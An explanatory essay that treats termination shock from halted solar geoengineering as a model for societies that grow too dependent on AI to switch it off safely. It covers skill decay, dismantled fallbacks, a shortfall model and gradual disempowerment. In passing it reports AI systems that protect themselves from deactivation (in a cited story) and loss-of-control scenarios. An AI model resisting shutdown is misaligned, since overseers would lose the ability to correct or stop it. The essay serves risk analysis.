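# Termination shock as a model for AI systems that become too costly to switch off

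## Termination shock in solar geoengineering

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if people cooled the planet with large-scale solar geoengineering and then suddenly stopped. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management (SRM), is a group of proposals for reflecting a small part of incoming sunlight back to space. No one has tried it on a scale that would alter the climate, so what scientists know about stopping it comes from computer simulations and a few accidental analogues, mainly volcanic eruptions.

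The same pattern can arise outside the climate. An intervention suppresses a problem without curing it, people adapt to the suppressed problem, and the harm from withdrawing the intervention grows while it works. A society that handed essential services to an AI system might likewise be unable to switch it off without a disaster. The climate case is a useful place to start because researchers have estimated how much cooling is too much to stop at once and how long an outage can last before it causes harm.

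### How the mask works

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray reflective particles, or sulphur dioxide that turns into such particles, into the stratosphere about 20 kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo cooled the globe by about 0.4°C in the two years after it erupted in 1991, according to *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption*, a web page from Reflective, a nonprofit that works on sunlight reflection.

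Climate scientists measure the effects of both greenhouse gases and the injected particles as radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. The gases add a positive forcing and the particles add a negative one. If the two cancel, the surface stays cool while the gases remain in the air, which researchers call masking. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Someone therefore has to keep replacing the particles and, if emissions continue, increase the amount every year.

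When the spraying stops, the negative forcing fades and the full greenhouse forcing acts on a surface much colder than it would have been without geoengineering. The surface then warms towards the temperature it would otherwise have reached, and decades of postponed warming occur within a few years.

### What the simulations found

Matthews and Caldeira (2008) describe an early and much-cited experiment in *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, a conference summary of work they had published in full the year before. They used a climate model of intermediate complexity with a carbon cycle, assumed business-as-usual emissions, and reduced the model's sunlight to offset the warming. When they restored the sunlight, the simulated planet warmed at up to 20 times the present rate, or as much as 4°C per decade according to ClimateSight's *Modelling Geoengineering*.

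The carbon cycle made the termination shock worse. Plants and soils take up more carbon when carbon dioxide is plentiful and temperatures are low, as they are during solar dimming. In the model, the land and oceans stored extra carbon while the dimming lasted, then released some of it when the heat returned.

In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models running the same experiment, known as G2. Carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year from its preindustrial level, and each modelling group reduced the simulated sunlight just enough to keep the planet's energy in balance. After 50 years they abruptly restored the sunlight and ran the models for another 20. At year 50, the runs with dimming were on average only 0.12°C warmer than preindustrial, compared with 1.33°C in matching runs without it.

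All 11 models warmed quickly after geoengineering stopped. The temperature gap between the runs with and without geoengineering shrank to about 37 percent of its starting size in an average of 6.3 years (the e-folding time). In the first decade after the stop, the planet warmed about four times as fast as in the runs without geoengineering, with a range of 2.4 to 7 times across models, and rainfall increased about seven times as fast. The Arctic warmed by roughly 2.4°C per decade instead of 0.7°C. Plant growth slowed in some models and sped up in others, and regional rainfall patterns were almost as inconsistent.

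G2 switches off geoengineering instantly, whereas a real aerosol layer would take time to clear. Jones and colleagues checked the effect of this difference in one of the models, using a run with simulated aerosols that took a year or two to clear. The e-folding time was 8.3 years instead of 6.4, so the change was slower but still the same kind of event.

The figures of 20 times and 4 times differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Matthews and Caldeira compared their peak rate of warming with the present-day rate, while Jones and colleagues compared a ten-year average with a scenario in which carbon dioxide was already rising quickly. Part of the difference is real, because a business-as-usual world that has masked more warming has more to release, and geoengineering in G2 stopped after only 50 years.

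The speed of the rebound may matter more to living things than its final size. Each species tolerates a limited range of temperatures, and the areas within that range shift as the climate warms, so ecologists can express warming as a speed in kilometres per year. One group of ecologists and climate scientists calculated this speed for a scenario in which spraying begins in 2020, releases five million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year (a quarter of Pinatubo's output) and ends abruptly in 2070. In the decade after the stop, temperature bands on land moved at a median of 10.4 kilometres a year, whereas animals have been shifting their ranges in response to recent warming at about 1.7 kilometres a year.

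If solar geoengineering stopped suddenly, species would have to move almost three times as fast as under the same greenhouse warming without geoengineering, according to one of the study's scientists in the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. The group deliberately chose a sudden start and a sudden stop to find the upper bound. The same commentary notes that the result does not rule out every scheme, since cooling could also help ecosystems threatened by heat.

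Later work has covered particular regions and longer timescales. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination*, examined extreme weather over China in simulations where spraying begins under moderate emissions and later ends. Temperatures and heat extremes rebounded within three to five years and rose above the levels in runs with no intervention. This overshoot is odd because most models in G2 ended slightly cooler than in matching runs without intervention, by about 0.2°C on average. The ocean had taken up less heat during the decades when warming was masked. A few years of extremes in one country are noisy, so the overshoot needs to be confirmed elsewhere before it is treated as a general feature.

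Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, repeated the G2 set-up with simulated sulphur injections in place of a dimmed sun and ran it for 150 years. Two of their injection strategies had identical temperature targets, but the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, kept weakening under one and stopped weakening under the other. Two worlds with masked warming can therefore have the same temperatures but quite different oceans, and it takes a long run to see the difference. Anyone predicting what a stop would uncover would need to know which of the two worlds they were in.

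### Three conditions for a shock

Nearly all of these experiments assume the worst case, in which a large amount of cooling stops instantly and never resumes. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, objected that researchers had spent years on how bad a termination would be and hardly any time on what would cause one. They distinguished forced termination, in which an attack or disaster ends the spraying against the operators' wishes, from elective termination, in which someone with the power to stop it chooses to. They defined termination shock as a rapid and substantial rise in global temperature after SRM ends. This happens only if the cooling is large, the stop is sudden, and the interruption lasts.

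There is no agreed threshold for a dangerous rate of warming, so Parker and Irvine took one from the standard emissions scenarios. The planet's peak warming rate is about 0.2°C per decade in the most optimistic scenario and about 0.5°C per decade in the most pessimistic. They chose the lower rate, which an earlier author had also proposed as a limit for terminations.

They then needed to know how quickly the surface responds when forcing changes all at once. In simulations where carbon dioxide quadruples overnight, about half of the eventual warming arrives within ten years. The rest takes far longer, because the deep ocean is slow to heat, and even after a century only about three quarters has arrived. If half of the masked warming returns in the first decade, and that half may not exceed 0.2°C, then the most cooling that anyone could safely stop at once is

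0.2°C ÷ 0.5 = 0.4°C.

Operators could turn the system off at any time without a shock if the stop would add less warming than this limit, but they begin to depend on the system once it would add more. The limit does not include any greenhouse warming under way at the time, which would add to the total.

The 0.4°C figure depends on how the cooling is defined. The "half" in the calculation is half of the equilibrium warming, which the planet would take centuries to reach in full. The 6.3-year e-folding time in G2 instead describes the return to the temperature that the unmasked world has at that moment, and about 80 percent of that gap closes in a decade. If the cooling is defined as the temperature difference between the masked and unmasked worlds at the same moment, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25°C. Parker and Irvine's "a few tenths of a degree" covers both answers and is probably the right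 level of precision.

This programme would need only modest hardware. Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, found that in four current models, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide sprayed per year cools the planet by about 0.1°C. At that rate, 0.4°C of cooling would take roughly four million tonnes a year, about a fifth of what the Pinatubo eruption released. They warn that the models may agree partly because they represent aerosols in similar ways.

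The second condition, suddenness, limits how fast operators can phase out the cooling. If they may let the planet warm by no more than 0.2°C per decade, each degree of cooling takes at least 50 years to phase out. At the pessimistic scenario's 0.5°C per decade it would take 20, but most scientists regard that rate as dangerous in itself. For comparison, *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) simulates phasing out several kinds of climate intervention over five years each and describes this as a rapid cessation.

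Operators would need to adjust a phase-out on this scale as it proceeded. In *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change*, MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith tested feedback control, in which operators measure the temperature and adjust the spraying to keep the rate of change within bounds. This worked in their climate model, but holding warming to 0.1°C per decade required 160 years of geoengineering under a medium-emissions scenario and nearly twice as long under a higher-emissions one.

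As Parker and Irvine conclude, SRM can be stopped once it has begun, despite the common claim that it can't. Operators can stop a small programme at any time, but phasing out a large one would take longer than most governments, and many states, have lasted.

### How long an outage can last

People outside the field tend to miss the third condition. The temperature does not rise the day after spraying fails, so there is time to restore it. Parker and Irvine call this time the buffer period, and it results from two separate delays.

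The first is in the aerosol. Observations after volcanic eruptions show that the stratospheric layer has an e-folding time of about one year, so the share remaining after *t* years is e^(−*t*). That is 98 percent after a week, 92 percent after a month and about half after eight months.

The second delay is that the surface warms slowly. Even if the spraying's whole cooling effect vanished at once, only about 7 percent of the eventual warming would appear within a month, and about 25 percent within a year. In a real outage the cooling effect would also fade gradually, and combining the two delays gives, very roughly, 12 percent of the eventual warming by the end of the first year. Parker and Irvine declined to set an exact limit, but judged that temperatures would not rise appreciably if spraying resumed within a few months.

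The length of the buffer depends heavily on the method. Marine cloud brightening would spray sea salt to whiten low clouds, but rain removes the particles within days. The first delay therefore almost disappears, and the slow response of land and sea leaves weeks to act, compared with months for stratospheric aerosols.

For years, hardly any studies simulated a temporary outage. *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2024) used a full climate model to simulate a permanent stop, a ten-year phase-out, and interruptions of one and two years. The results were used to train an emulator, a much simpler model that reproduces the global temperature with a tiny fraction of the computation. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) reports that the one-year interruption of a large deployment lost about 20 percent of the cooling, without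 a rapid rise in temperature, and that the cooling returned quickly once spraying resumed. This is consistent with the rough 12 percent above, because the 20 percent is a share of the cooling achieved so far, while the 12 percent is a share of a final equilibrium well beyond it.

A second year without spraying is more concerning. Reflective used the same emulator for a smaller programme that had reached 0.5°C of cooling after ten years, and found that about 0.2°C of that cooling was gone two years after spraying stopped. Parker and Irvine's threshold allows that much warming over a whole decade. Because the threshold is a ten-year average, it doesn't capture a jump early in the decade. It is unclear whether it should, since SRM360 lists the effect of short-term warming rates on societies and ecosystems as unknown.

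Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) noted in *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* that research on the timing of deployment had still covered only a limited number of large, long programmes. Their new emulator can model regional effects, and also several countries spraying at once without coordinating, where any one of them might stop on its own.

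### A partial real case: the 2020 shipping rule

Ships have been brightening clouds unintentionally for more than a century. Sulphur from their fuel forms particles that make low clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight, which has offset a little of the warming from greenhouse gases. On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cut the permitted sulphur content of marine fuel from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent to reduce air pollution. The particles last only days, so the cooling from the removed sulphur ended almost at once.

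Researchers disagree about how much warming the 2020 sulfur cap for shipping uncovered, and record global temperatures in 2023 and 2024 intensified the debate. Yuan and colleagues (2024), whose paper has "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock" in its title, estimated a forcing of 0.2 watts per square metre averaged over the ocean, with a wide margin of error. They thought it could double the rate of warming in the 2020s compared with the rate since 1980. Skeie and colleagues (2024) compared several models in *Multi-model effective radiative forcing of the 2020 sulfur cap for shipping* and estimated only 0.06 to 0.09 watts per square metre averaged over the whole globe. Hansen and colleagues (2025) argued for a much higher figure, about 0.5, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*.

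The rule of thumb behind the 0.4°C threshold can put these estimates on one scale. Averaged over the whole globe, the ocean figure of 0.2 watts becomes about 0.14. If a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3°C, a mid-range assumption, each watt eventually adds about 0.8°C, half of it within a decade. Over ten years, the low estimates then imply about 0.02 to 0.04°C of extra warming, the middle one implies about 0.06°C, and Hansen's implies 0.2°C. The middle estimate is well short of doubling the warming rate, which would require the ocean surface to respond much faster than the rule of thumb implies.

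Only the highest estimate reaches Parker and Irvine's limit. The stop was sudden and has lasted, which meets two of the three conditions, but on most estimates the mask was not large enough to meet the third. The episode is therefore limited evidence about termination shock. It does confirm that removing a cooling pollutant exposes warming that was already due. It also suggests that after a small termination, scientists may argue for years about how much of the warming it caused, because natural variability and other changes in pollution affect the same record.

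### Opinion in 2026

Climate scientists broadly agree that if solar geoengineering were masking a large amount of warming, stopping it suddenly and not restarting it would cause rapid and damaging warming. *Geoengineering: Assessing Risks in the Era of Planetary Security*, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, counts termination shock among three global catastrophic risks of geoengineering. Scientists disagree about how likely such an event is and how reassuring the ways of avoiding it are.

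In June 2026 four prominent climate scientists, Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, published a warning centred on termination shock in the *Guardian*. According to the summary in CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), they argued that spraying, once begun, would have to continue without a lapse for a century or more. The same year SRM360, an information site on sunlight reflection, described the risk as possibly manageable, because every country would have a reason to prevent a shock and because an outage would take a long time to do harm. Parker and Irvine had reached a similar judgement in 2018 and proposed spare equipment and shared control as safeguards. They also granted that a world using SRM could become locked in to it, and that a global catastrophe might end the spraying when people were least able to cope with a second one.

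The two camps are closer on the timescale than their tone suggests. The optimists' own phase-out figures also imply a century or more, since withdrawing two degrees of cooling at 0.2°C per decade takes 100 years. The camps differ mostly on whether any arrangement of governments could keep a programme running, and then wind it down on schedule, over that long a period. Climate models can't settle that, but they do show that the problem would be smaller if there were less warming to mask. Both sides agree that emissions need to be cut.

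## When switching off an AI system would cause a comparable shock

The three conditions that Parker and Irvine set for a termination shock (a large mask, a sudden stop and a lasting interruption) apply fairly directly to AI. Switching off an AI system would cause a comparable shock if the system provided much of an essential service, stopped suddenly, and took longer to replace than the buffer period. This could happen even if the off switch worked perfectly.

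No one appears to have developed this comparison at length. The closest attempt is an essay by Kaminov (2026), *When Intelligence Becomes Infrastructure*, which defines an "AI Withdrawal Shock" as a rapid decline in how well institutions perform once they lose AI assistance that essential systems depend on. Kaminov lists seven factors that would determine how severe the shock is, including how much independent expertise remains, whether another model could take over, and how quickly people could rebuild lost skills. These overlap heavily with the geoengineering conditions, but the essay never mentions geoengineering and offers no model or measurements. *When Governance Lags* compares solar geoengineering with AI, gene editing and carbon removal, but focuses on governance and restraint. The comparison below therefore combines separate literatures on climate, business continuity, skill loss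 and AI risk, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The three conditions

The size of a climate mask is a single number in degrees, but AI has no equivalent measure. The share of work that a system does is only a starting point, because the shock of switching it off depends on whether an essential service would continue. An AI that writes 90 percent of a company's marketing emails, for example, could stop tomorrow without hurting anyone.

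*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a paper on AI in British financial firms, sorts dependencies by what would happen to a service if it lost its AI. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could fall back on a manual process or simpler software, and irreducible if the service would go down. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that answers customers' first questions at a firm that still has a staffed contact centre. Another is a model that screens payments for suspicious transactions at a firm that has decommissioned its older rule-based software. Both systems might handle nearly all the routine work, but only the payments model is irreducible. The chatbot could become irreducible if the firm cut its contact centre to save money.

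AI systems can stop suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, 19 days after the order. This was an elective termination because a government chose it, although the company objected.

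The other two conditions were missing. One model had been public for three days, too short for anyone to reorganise an essential service around it. The other had gone only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also argued that other public models had comparable capabilities. The same order would be much harder to carry out for a model that hospitals and banks had used for five years.

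In the climate case, whether a stop counts as sudden depends on the rate of warming. Withdrawing an AI system is sudden if it removes capacity faster than people and fallbacks can replace it. A month's notice might therefore be generous for a translation agency but too short for an air traffic control centre.

Financial regulators already have a near equivalent of the buffer period. British firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important business service, which is the most disruption the service could tolerably suffer, and show that they could stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Shelby points out that a tolerance measured in hours of downtime misses a common way for AI to fail. A credit-scoring model may keep returning scores on time and in the right format while they become steadily less accurate because the firm has started lending to a different kind of customer.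 The buffer can then run out before anyone knows the service has failed. Kaminov suggests the simpler test of asking whether an organisation could continue safely, though not necessarily at full speed, for a week, a month or a year without its best AI systems.

### What the AI would be masking

Greenhouse gases accumulate while solar geoengineering masks the warming they cause. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of solar geoengineering, describes this hidden warming as ecological debt and a termination shock as a default on it. The equivalent for an AI system is a growing inability to provide its service in any other way, which has three likely sources: lost human skill, dismantled alternatives, and workloads that only AI made possible.

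People lose skills they stop using, and the loss doesn't show in the results while AI does the work. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends giving less-experienced workers periodic tasks without AI, which can reveal whether AI is speeding up their learning or "masking skill loss."

Firms have a reason to let workers' skills decline. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that must decide how much to involve a worker in a task that AI does better. Involving the worker lowers output today but preserves skill for when the AI fails. In the simplest version, with a single firm, preserving that skill is the only reason to accept lower output, and it is worth less as the AI becomes more reliable. When workers are free to change jobs, a more reliable AI can either raise or lower the firm's investment in their skills, because it reduces the need for a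 fallback but also changes how much workers can learn on the job.

This model covers ordinary failures, in which the AI is unavailable or cannot handle a case. A reserve of skill large enough for those failures could be far too small for a lasting shutdown across a whole industry. Every firm would need its reserve at once, and there would be few spare experts to hire.

Alternatives disappear for similar reasons. Once an AI system works well, it is expensive to keep the old software running, pay a second supplier or staff a manual process. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if it remains in the firm's documents after the firm has shut it down or let it deteriorate. His main example is human oversight, which protects a service only if there are enough people with the competence and practice to work without the AI.

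*The Geoengineering Put* describes a climate version of the same process. Masking the warming lowers the price of carbon, which lowers the reward for inventing ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Geoengineering therefore discourages the research that would make it possible to stop geoengineering. This holds when there is no risk of termination. When there is a risk, carbon removal becomes more valuable because it reduces the warming that would return if geoengineering stopped, and the two technologies can support each other. If the same logic applies to AI, organisations that are certain their AI will never stop will let the alternatives disappear, which makes a stop much worse, while organisations that expect an occasional stop have a reason to fund alternatives. This is an analogy with a climate model, though, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI.

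The remaining source of such a shock is work that people never did. If AI lets a hospital read ten times as many scans, there is no former workforce to call back for the extra scans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an extreme case in which AI runs a fully automated world and then stops working. By then it has replaced human-made machines with robot factories and specialised computers that people cannot operate or maintain. Survivors would have to rebuild with their own labour and recover whatever technology they could, possibly from a primitive level. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's existence. A mild version requires only a codebase or delivery network too intricate for the remaining staff to run by hand.

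### The shortfall after a stop

A simple model can combine these pieces. At each moment *t* after the stop,

shortfall(*t*) = service needed(*t*) − [people(*t*) + fallbacks(*t*) + stocks(*t*)].

"Service needed" is the minimum that prevents failure, which may be well below the normal level. "People" is the work that staff can do without the AI, "fallbacks" covers simpler software and other suppliers, and "stocks" covers anything prepared in advance, such as goods in a warehouse or next week's timetable. The service fails while the shortfall is above zero. Lost skill reduces the people term, dismantled alternatives reduce the fallbacks term, and workloads that only AI made possible increase the service needed. The event that stops the AI may also increase the service needed. For example, a war could cut a hospital off from its AI supplier and also bring in more patients.

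In this illustrative example with invented numbers, a service handles 100 units of work a week, of which AI does 60 and people do 40. The service fails if it handles fewer than 80. When the AI stops, the organisation can draw on a reserve of recalled staff, retrained staff and simpler software.

Suppose the reserve can supply 20 units immediately and grows by 5 units each week. Just after the stop, the organisation can do 40 + 20 = 60 units, which is 20 short of the minimum. It reaches the minimum after 20 ÷ 5 = 4 weeks.

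If skills have decayed, the reserve might start at 5 units and grow by only 2 a week. The organisation could then do 45 units, which is 35 short, and recovery would take 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5 weeks. The AI does the same amount of work in both cases, and an outside observer would see no difference between them before the stop.

Recovery takes about four times as long in the decayed case as in the healthy one, and nearly eight times as much essential work goes undone. The shortfall shrinks at a constant rate, so the total missing work is half the initial shortfall multiplied by the recovery time. That is 40 units in the healthy case and about 306 in the decayed one.

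The same numbers give the largest AI share that the organisation could stop at once without failure. If the AI does *a* units, people do 100 − *a*. With a reserve of *R*, the service survives if

100 − *a* + *R* ≥ 80, so *a* ≤ 20 + *R*.

The limit is 40 units with the healthy reserve and 25 with the decayed one. This limit corresponds to the few tenths of a degree of cooling that operators could safely stop at once. The 20 in the formula is slack, the gap between the normal level of service and the minimum. An organisation with no slack would have a limit equal to its reserve.

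A buffer gives the reserve time to grow before harm begins. If users can tolerate a failed service for *T* weeks and the reserve grows by *g* units a week, the limit becomes 20 + *R* + *gT*.

| | Healthy reserve | Decayed reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve at the stop | 20 units | 5 units |
| Weekly growth | 5 units | 2 units |
| Time to restore service | 4 weeks | 17.5 weeks |
| Largest AI share that can stop at once | 40 units | 25 units |
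| The same, with a one-week buffer | 45 units | 27 units |
| Weeks of harm after a 60-unit stop, with a one-week buffer | 3 | 16.5 |

The extra week helps the prepared organisation more, because its reserve grows faster. Either organisation could stop its 60-unit system without harm only if the buffer lasted for the whole recovery.

Unlike patience, a stockpile can top up a partial service. One week's minimum supply, 80 units, would cover the entire gap in the healthy case with half left over. In the decayed case it would last about two and a half weeks, and the service would then be 30 units short with 15 weeks still to go. Many services can't store their output at all. A hospital, for example, can't stockpile diagnoses for patients who have not yet arrived.

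The example assumes that people can still do their 40 units of work after the AI is switched off. If they relied on the AI for some of that work, each unit they can't do without it adds one to the shortfall.

It also assumes that the reserve grows at a steady rate, which is probably too kind to an organisation whose skills have nearly gone. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose a model in which learning depends on what people can already do. If *H* is human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and people have taken back all of the work, capability grows at the rate

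α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

Here α is the speed of learning and ε is a small allowance for relearning from nothing, set at 0.01. The rate is about 0.26α at half of full capability and about 0.06α at 5 percent, less than a quarter as fast. A decayed reserve should therefore be both smaller and slower to grow, as in the worked example.

Park and colleagues go further and argue that a society that had delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. Their model also has a threshold, at roughly 85 percent of expert human performance, above which improvements in AI make human capability collapse. They say existing evidence supports the model's rates of skill loss but not its thresholds, and they call this one a hypothesis. Their claim that the loss is nearly irreversible depends heavily on the parameter ε, which textbooks, training schools and apprenticeships all raise. When Park and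 colleagues increase ε from 0.01 to 0.25, recovery time falls from about 78 of the model's time units to 28. The warning therefore seems most plausible for skills that nobody has written down and only a few people still practise.

### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference is how long operators have to act before a shutdown causes harm. With stratospheric aerosols, they have months. An AI system's output stops as soon as its servers shut down, and the time until harm depends on the service. It might be on the order of seconds for a system that balances a power grid, hours or days for one that processes payments, and months for one that searches for new drugs. If one model supports all three, its operators might have only seconds.

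AI buffers also depend on companies' choices, unlike the lifetime of a sulphate particle. Companies often cut stocks and spare staff to save money, so an estimate of an AI system's buffer may be out of date within a year.

The hidden debt also differs between the two cases. Much of the carbon dioxide whose warming geoengineering masks stays in the air for centuries, whereas people can retrain in months or years, so AI looks like the easier case in this respect. But stopping geoengineering returns the planet to roughly the temperature it would have had anyway, while stopping an AI system may leave a service worse off than if it had never adopted the AI, because the clerks who once did the work have left and would otherwise have stayed.

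A more basic objection is that AI does more than mask a problem. Geoengineering cools the planet only while it continues, but an AI system can discover a drug or repair software, and those results remain after it stops. The shortfall should therefore include only the work that people need continuously. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay that questions whether AI needs special treatment, goes further, claiming that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth about tenfold, so stopping it would end nearly all growth. The essay compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880.

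Lost growth matters, but it isn't a termination shock, because a society that stops growing keeps what it has. The electricity comparison also shows how the effect of a shutdown can change from one to the other over time. Stopping electricity in 1880 would mostly have meant giving up future benefits, but stopping it today would kill people within days, because so much has since been built around it.

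Lasting gains can include human skill, at least for a time. In an extension of their model, Park and colleagues let people put the time they save on one skill into another. If they reinvest all of it, their total capability ends up slightly higher than without AI. This benefit lasts only while AI is good at one skill and poor at the other. Once AI is good at both, people's skill at both declines, so in this model a workforce can't escape dependence indefinitely by moving on to harder tasks.

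Backups are less reliable for AI than for aircraft. A second fleet at a distant airfield would survive most events that could destroy the first, although Parker and Irvine acknowledge that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once. The natural backup for an AI model is another AI model, which may run in the same data centres or have the same flaw. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this common-mode failure, in which one weakness disables several services, from propagation, in which one service's failure brings down others that rely on it. Shelby adds that a single firm can't see how many others depend on the same supplier, so the whole sector may end up exposed even if each firm chooses sensibly.

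In the worked example, suppose that half of the healthy reserve is software that runs on the same model and stops with it. The reserve falls from 20 units to 10. Recovery takes 6 weeks instead of 4, and the largest share that could stop at once drops from 40 units to 30. Human reserves can overlap in a similar way, such as when ten companies count on the same few retired engineers.

The last difference is the most serious. After most geoengineering outages, the operators would want to resume spraying as soon as possible, but an AI system may have been switched off because it was dangerous, in which case restarting it or switching to a copy is not an option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that redundancy can preserve essential services during a shutdown, but extra instances of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt.

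Geoengineering could also turn out to be harmful. Parker and Irvine argue that side effects worse than a termination shock would probably appear while operators were still increasing the dose, early enough to stop safely. This argument is weaker for AI, because an update, a new tool or wider permissions can change what a system does long after people have come to rely on it.

Writers on loss of control over AI have noticed this dilemma. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems that manage energy use cause increasingly long blackouts. Countries respond by removing AI from critical infrastructure, but public services then deteriorate, which adds to the unrest. To estimate the damage, the playbook assumes that 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per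 megawatt-hour. This estimate covers the blackouts but not the separate cost of removing the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that extreme measures to contain an AI system could themselves be catastrophic to some degree, and argues for preparations that would speed up recovery.

In the shortfall model, an organisation with the decayed reserve could phase out the AI system without the service ever falling below its minimum, by removing 25 units of AI work at once and the other 35 at 2 units a week. The phase-out would take 17.5 weeks, exactly as long as the service would take to recover from an immediate stop. Without a larger reserve, the organisation would have to spend those 17.5 weeks with either a failed service or a dangerous system still running.

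## The case that dependence will rule out shutdown

An organisation that needs 17.5 weeks to stop using an AI system safely has a reason to delay, and that reason gets stronger if the organisation's own skills keep decaying. Some writers on AI risk expect whole societies to end up in this position. People would still have a working off switch and the legal right to use it, but switching the system off would be so disruptive that nobody would do it.

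### Where the argument comes from

The idea predates today's AI. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the future doesn't need us". It quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who imagined people handing decisions to machines because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching off the machines would amount to suicide. Kaczynski offered this as one of two possibilities; in the other, people kept control. The quotation drew much of the attention, although Joy's main concern was technology that could copy itself destructively, as The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted.

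Kaczynski's scenario doesn't require a hostile machine, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a modern version in which people gradually come to depend on AI without any coup. As AI makes business faster and more complicated, people can't keep up, so the only practical way to manage the new problems is to use more AI. People then have little reason to learn how anything works.

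Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that if AI ran a power grid, an easy off switch would be a hazard, because someone could trigger it by mistake or on purpose. The grid's operators might therefore make the AI harder to switch off, simply to keep the grid reliable. Dependence would then affect whether an easy off switch existed, as well as whether anyone was willing to use it.

The illustrative story "Autonomous Economy" ends with AI systems that protect themselves from deactivation. The argument about dependence doesn't rely on this separate problem, because by that point in the story people have already lost the ability to look after themselves, and reversing the process is no longer practical.

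More recent writers treat dependence as one route to gradual disempowerment, a term that *The Economics of p(doom)* takes from Kulveit and colleagues (2025). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a process in which important decisions pass to AI, people's influence over events declines, and the realistic ways of regaining it disappear. An organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it throughout, yet be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The paper treats this as avoidable, since people may keep enough expertise and substitutes to take decisions back.

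In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic. They consider transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, and expect its takeover of major decisions to be irreversible. Part of their reasoning is that human decision-makers would hold back growth. In their model, an economy that people still run grows at its historical rate of 1.75 percent a year, while one that AI runs could approach the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent. At these rates, after ten years the first economy would be 19 percent larger and the second would be 6 to 14 times its original size.

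The prospect of losing that growth could deter a shutdown as much as the fear of a termination shock. A country that tried to keep people in charge would also have to compete with countries that didn't. But the growth rates are assumptions about a fully automated economy, and a much smaller advantage would create much less pressure.

### How the cost of stopping rises

Dependence on AI begins when a firm automates a department to save money and its rivals follow to avoid losing customers. Each firm then saves more by closing the manual process it no longer uses. It bears only part of the resulting risk, because other firms would have needed to borrow its staff and equipment if AI systems stopped across the industry.

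Suppose there are ten firms, and each saves 3 units by closing its fallback. Each closure also adds 0.5 units to the expected losses of all ten firms. A firm that closes its fallback therefore gains 3 units and loses 0.5, so it does so whatever the others do. When all ten close, each saves 3 units but takes on 5 units of expected loss. They are all worse off than if they had all kept their fallbacks, although each made the best choice given what the others did.

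These numbers are invented, but they show how dependence can grow without anyone wanting it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible harms from AI, attributes what it calls enfeeblement to many individually rational choices adding up. It warns that a society might dismantle so much of what it needs to function without AI that it practically couldn't go back, even after the risks are plain.

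Skills fade once the fallback has closed, for the reasons that Singh and colleagues and Park and colleagues model. Fewer people then train for the work, and the remaining experts become more expensive. A manager who compares AI with human experts at this stage will find AI much cheaper, partly because of earlier decisions to use it.

Dependence also gives people a reason to oppose a shutdown. The supplier would lose revenue, as would companies that have built products on its system. Patients would wait longer, and some employees would lose their jobs. These people know a shutdown would harm them and can organise against it, whereas the people it would protect may not know they are in danger, and would never find out if it worked. Any plan to "just unplug it" therefore has to specify who would give the order and how they would overcome the objections.

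Some of the resistance to shutdown may be emotional. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to become attached to charming AI systems and protest against switching them off, and some people may want to give such systems rights. Attachment could protect even a system that performs no essential service, so it is a different obstacle from the loss of a hospital or a payments network.

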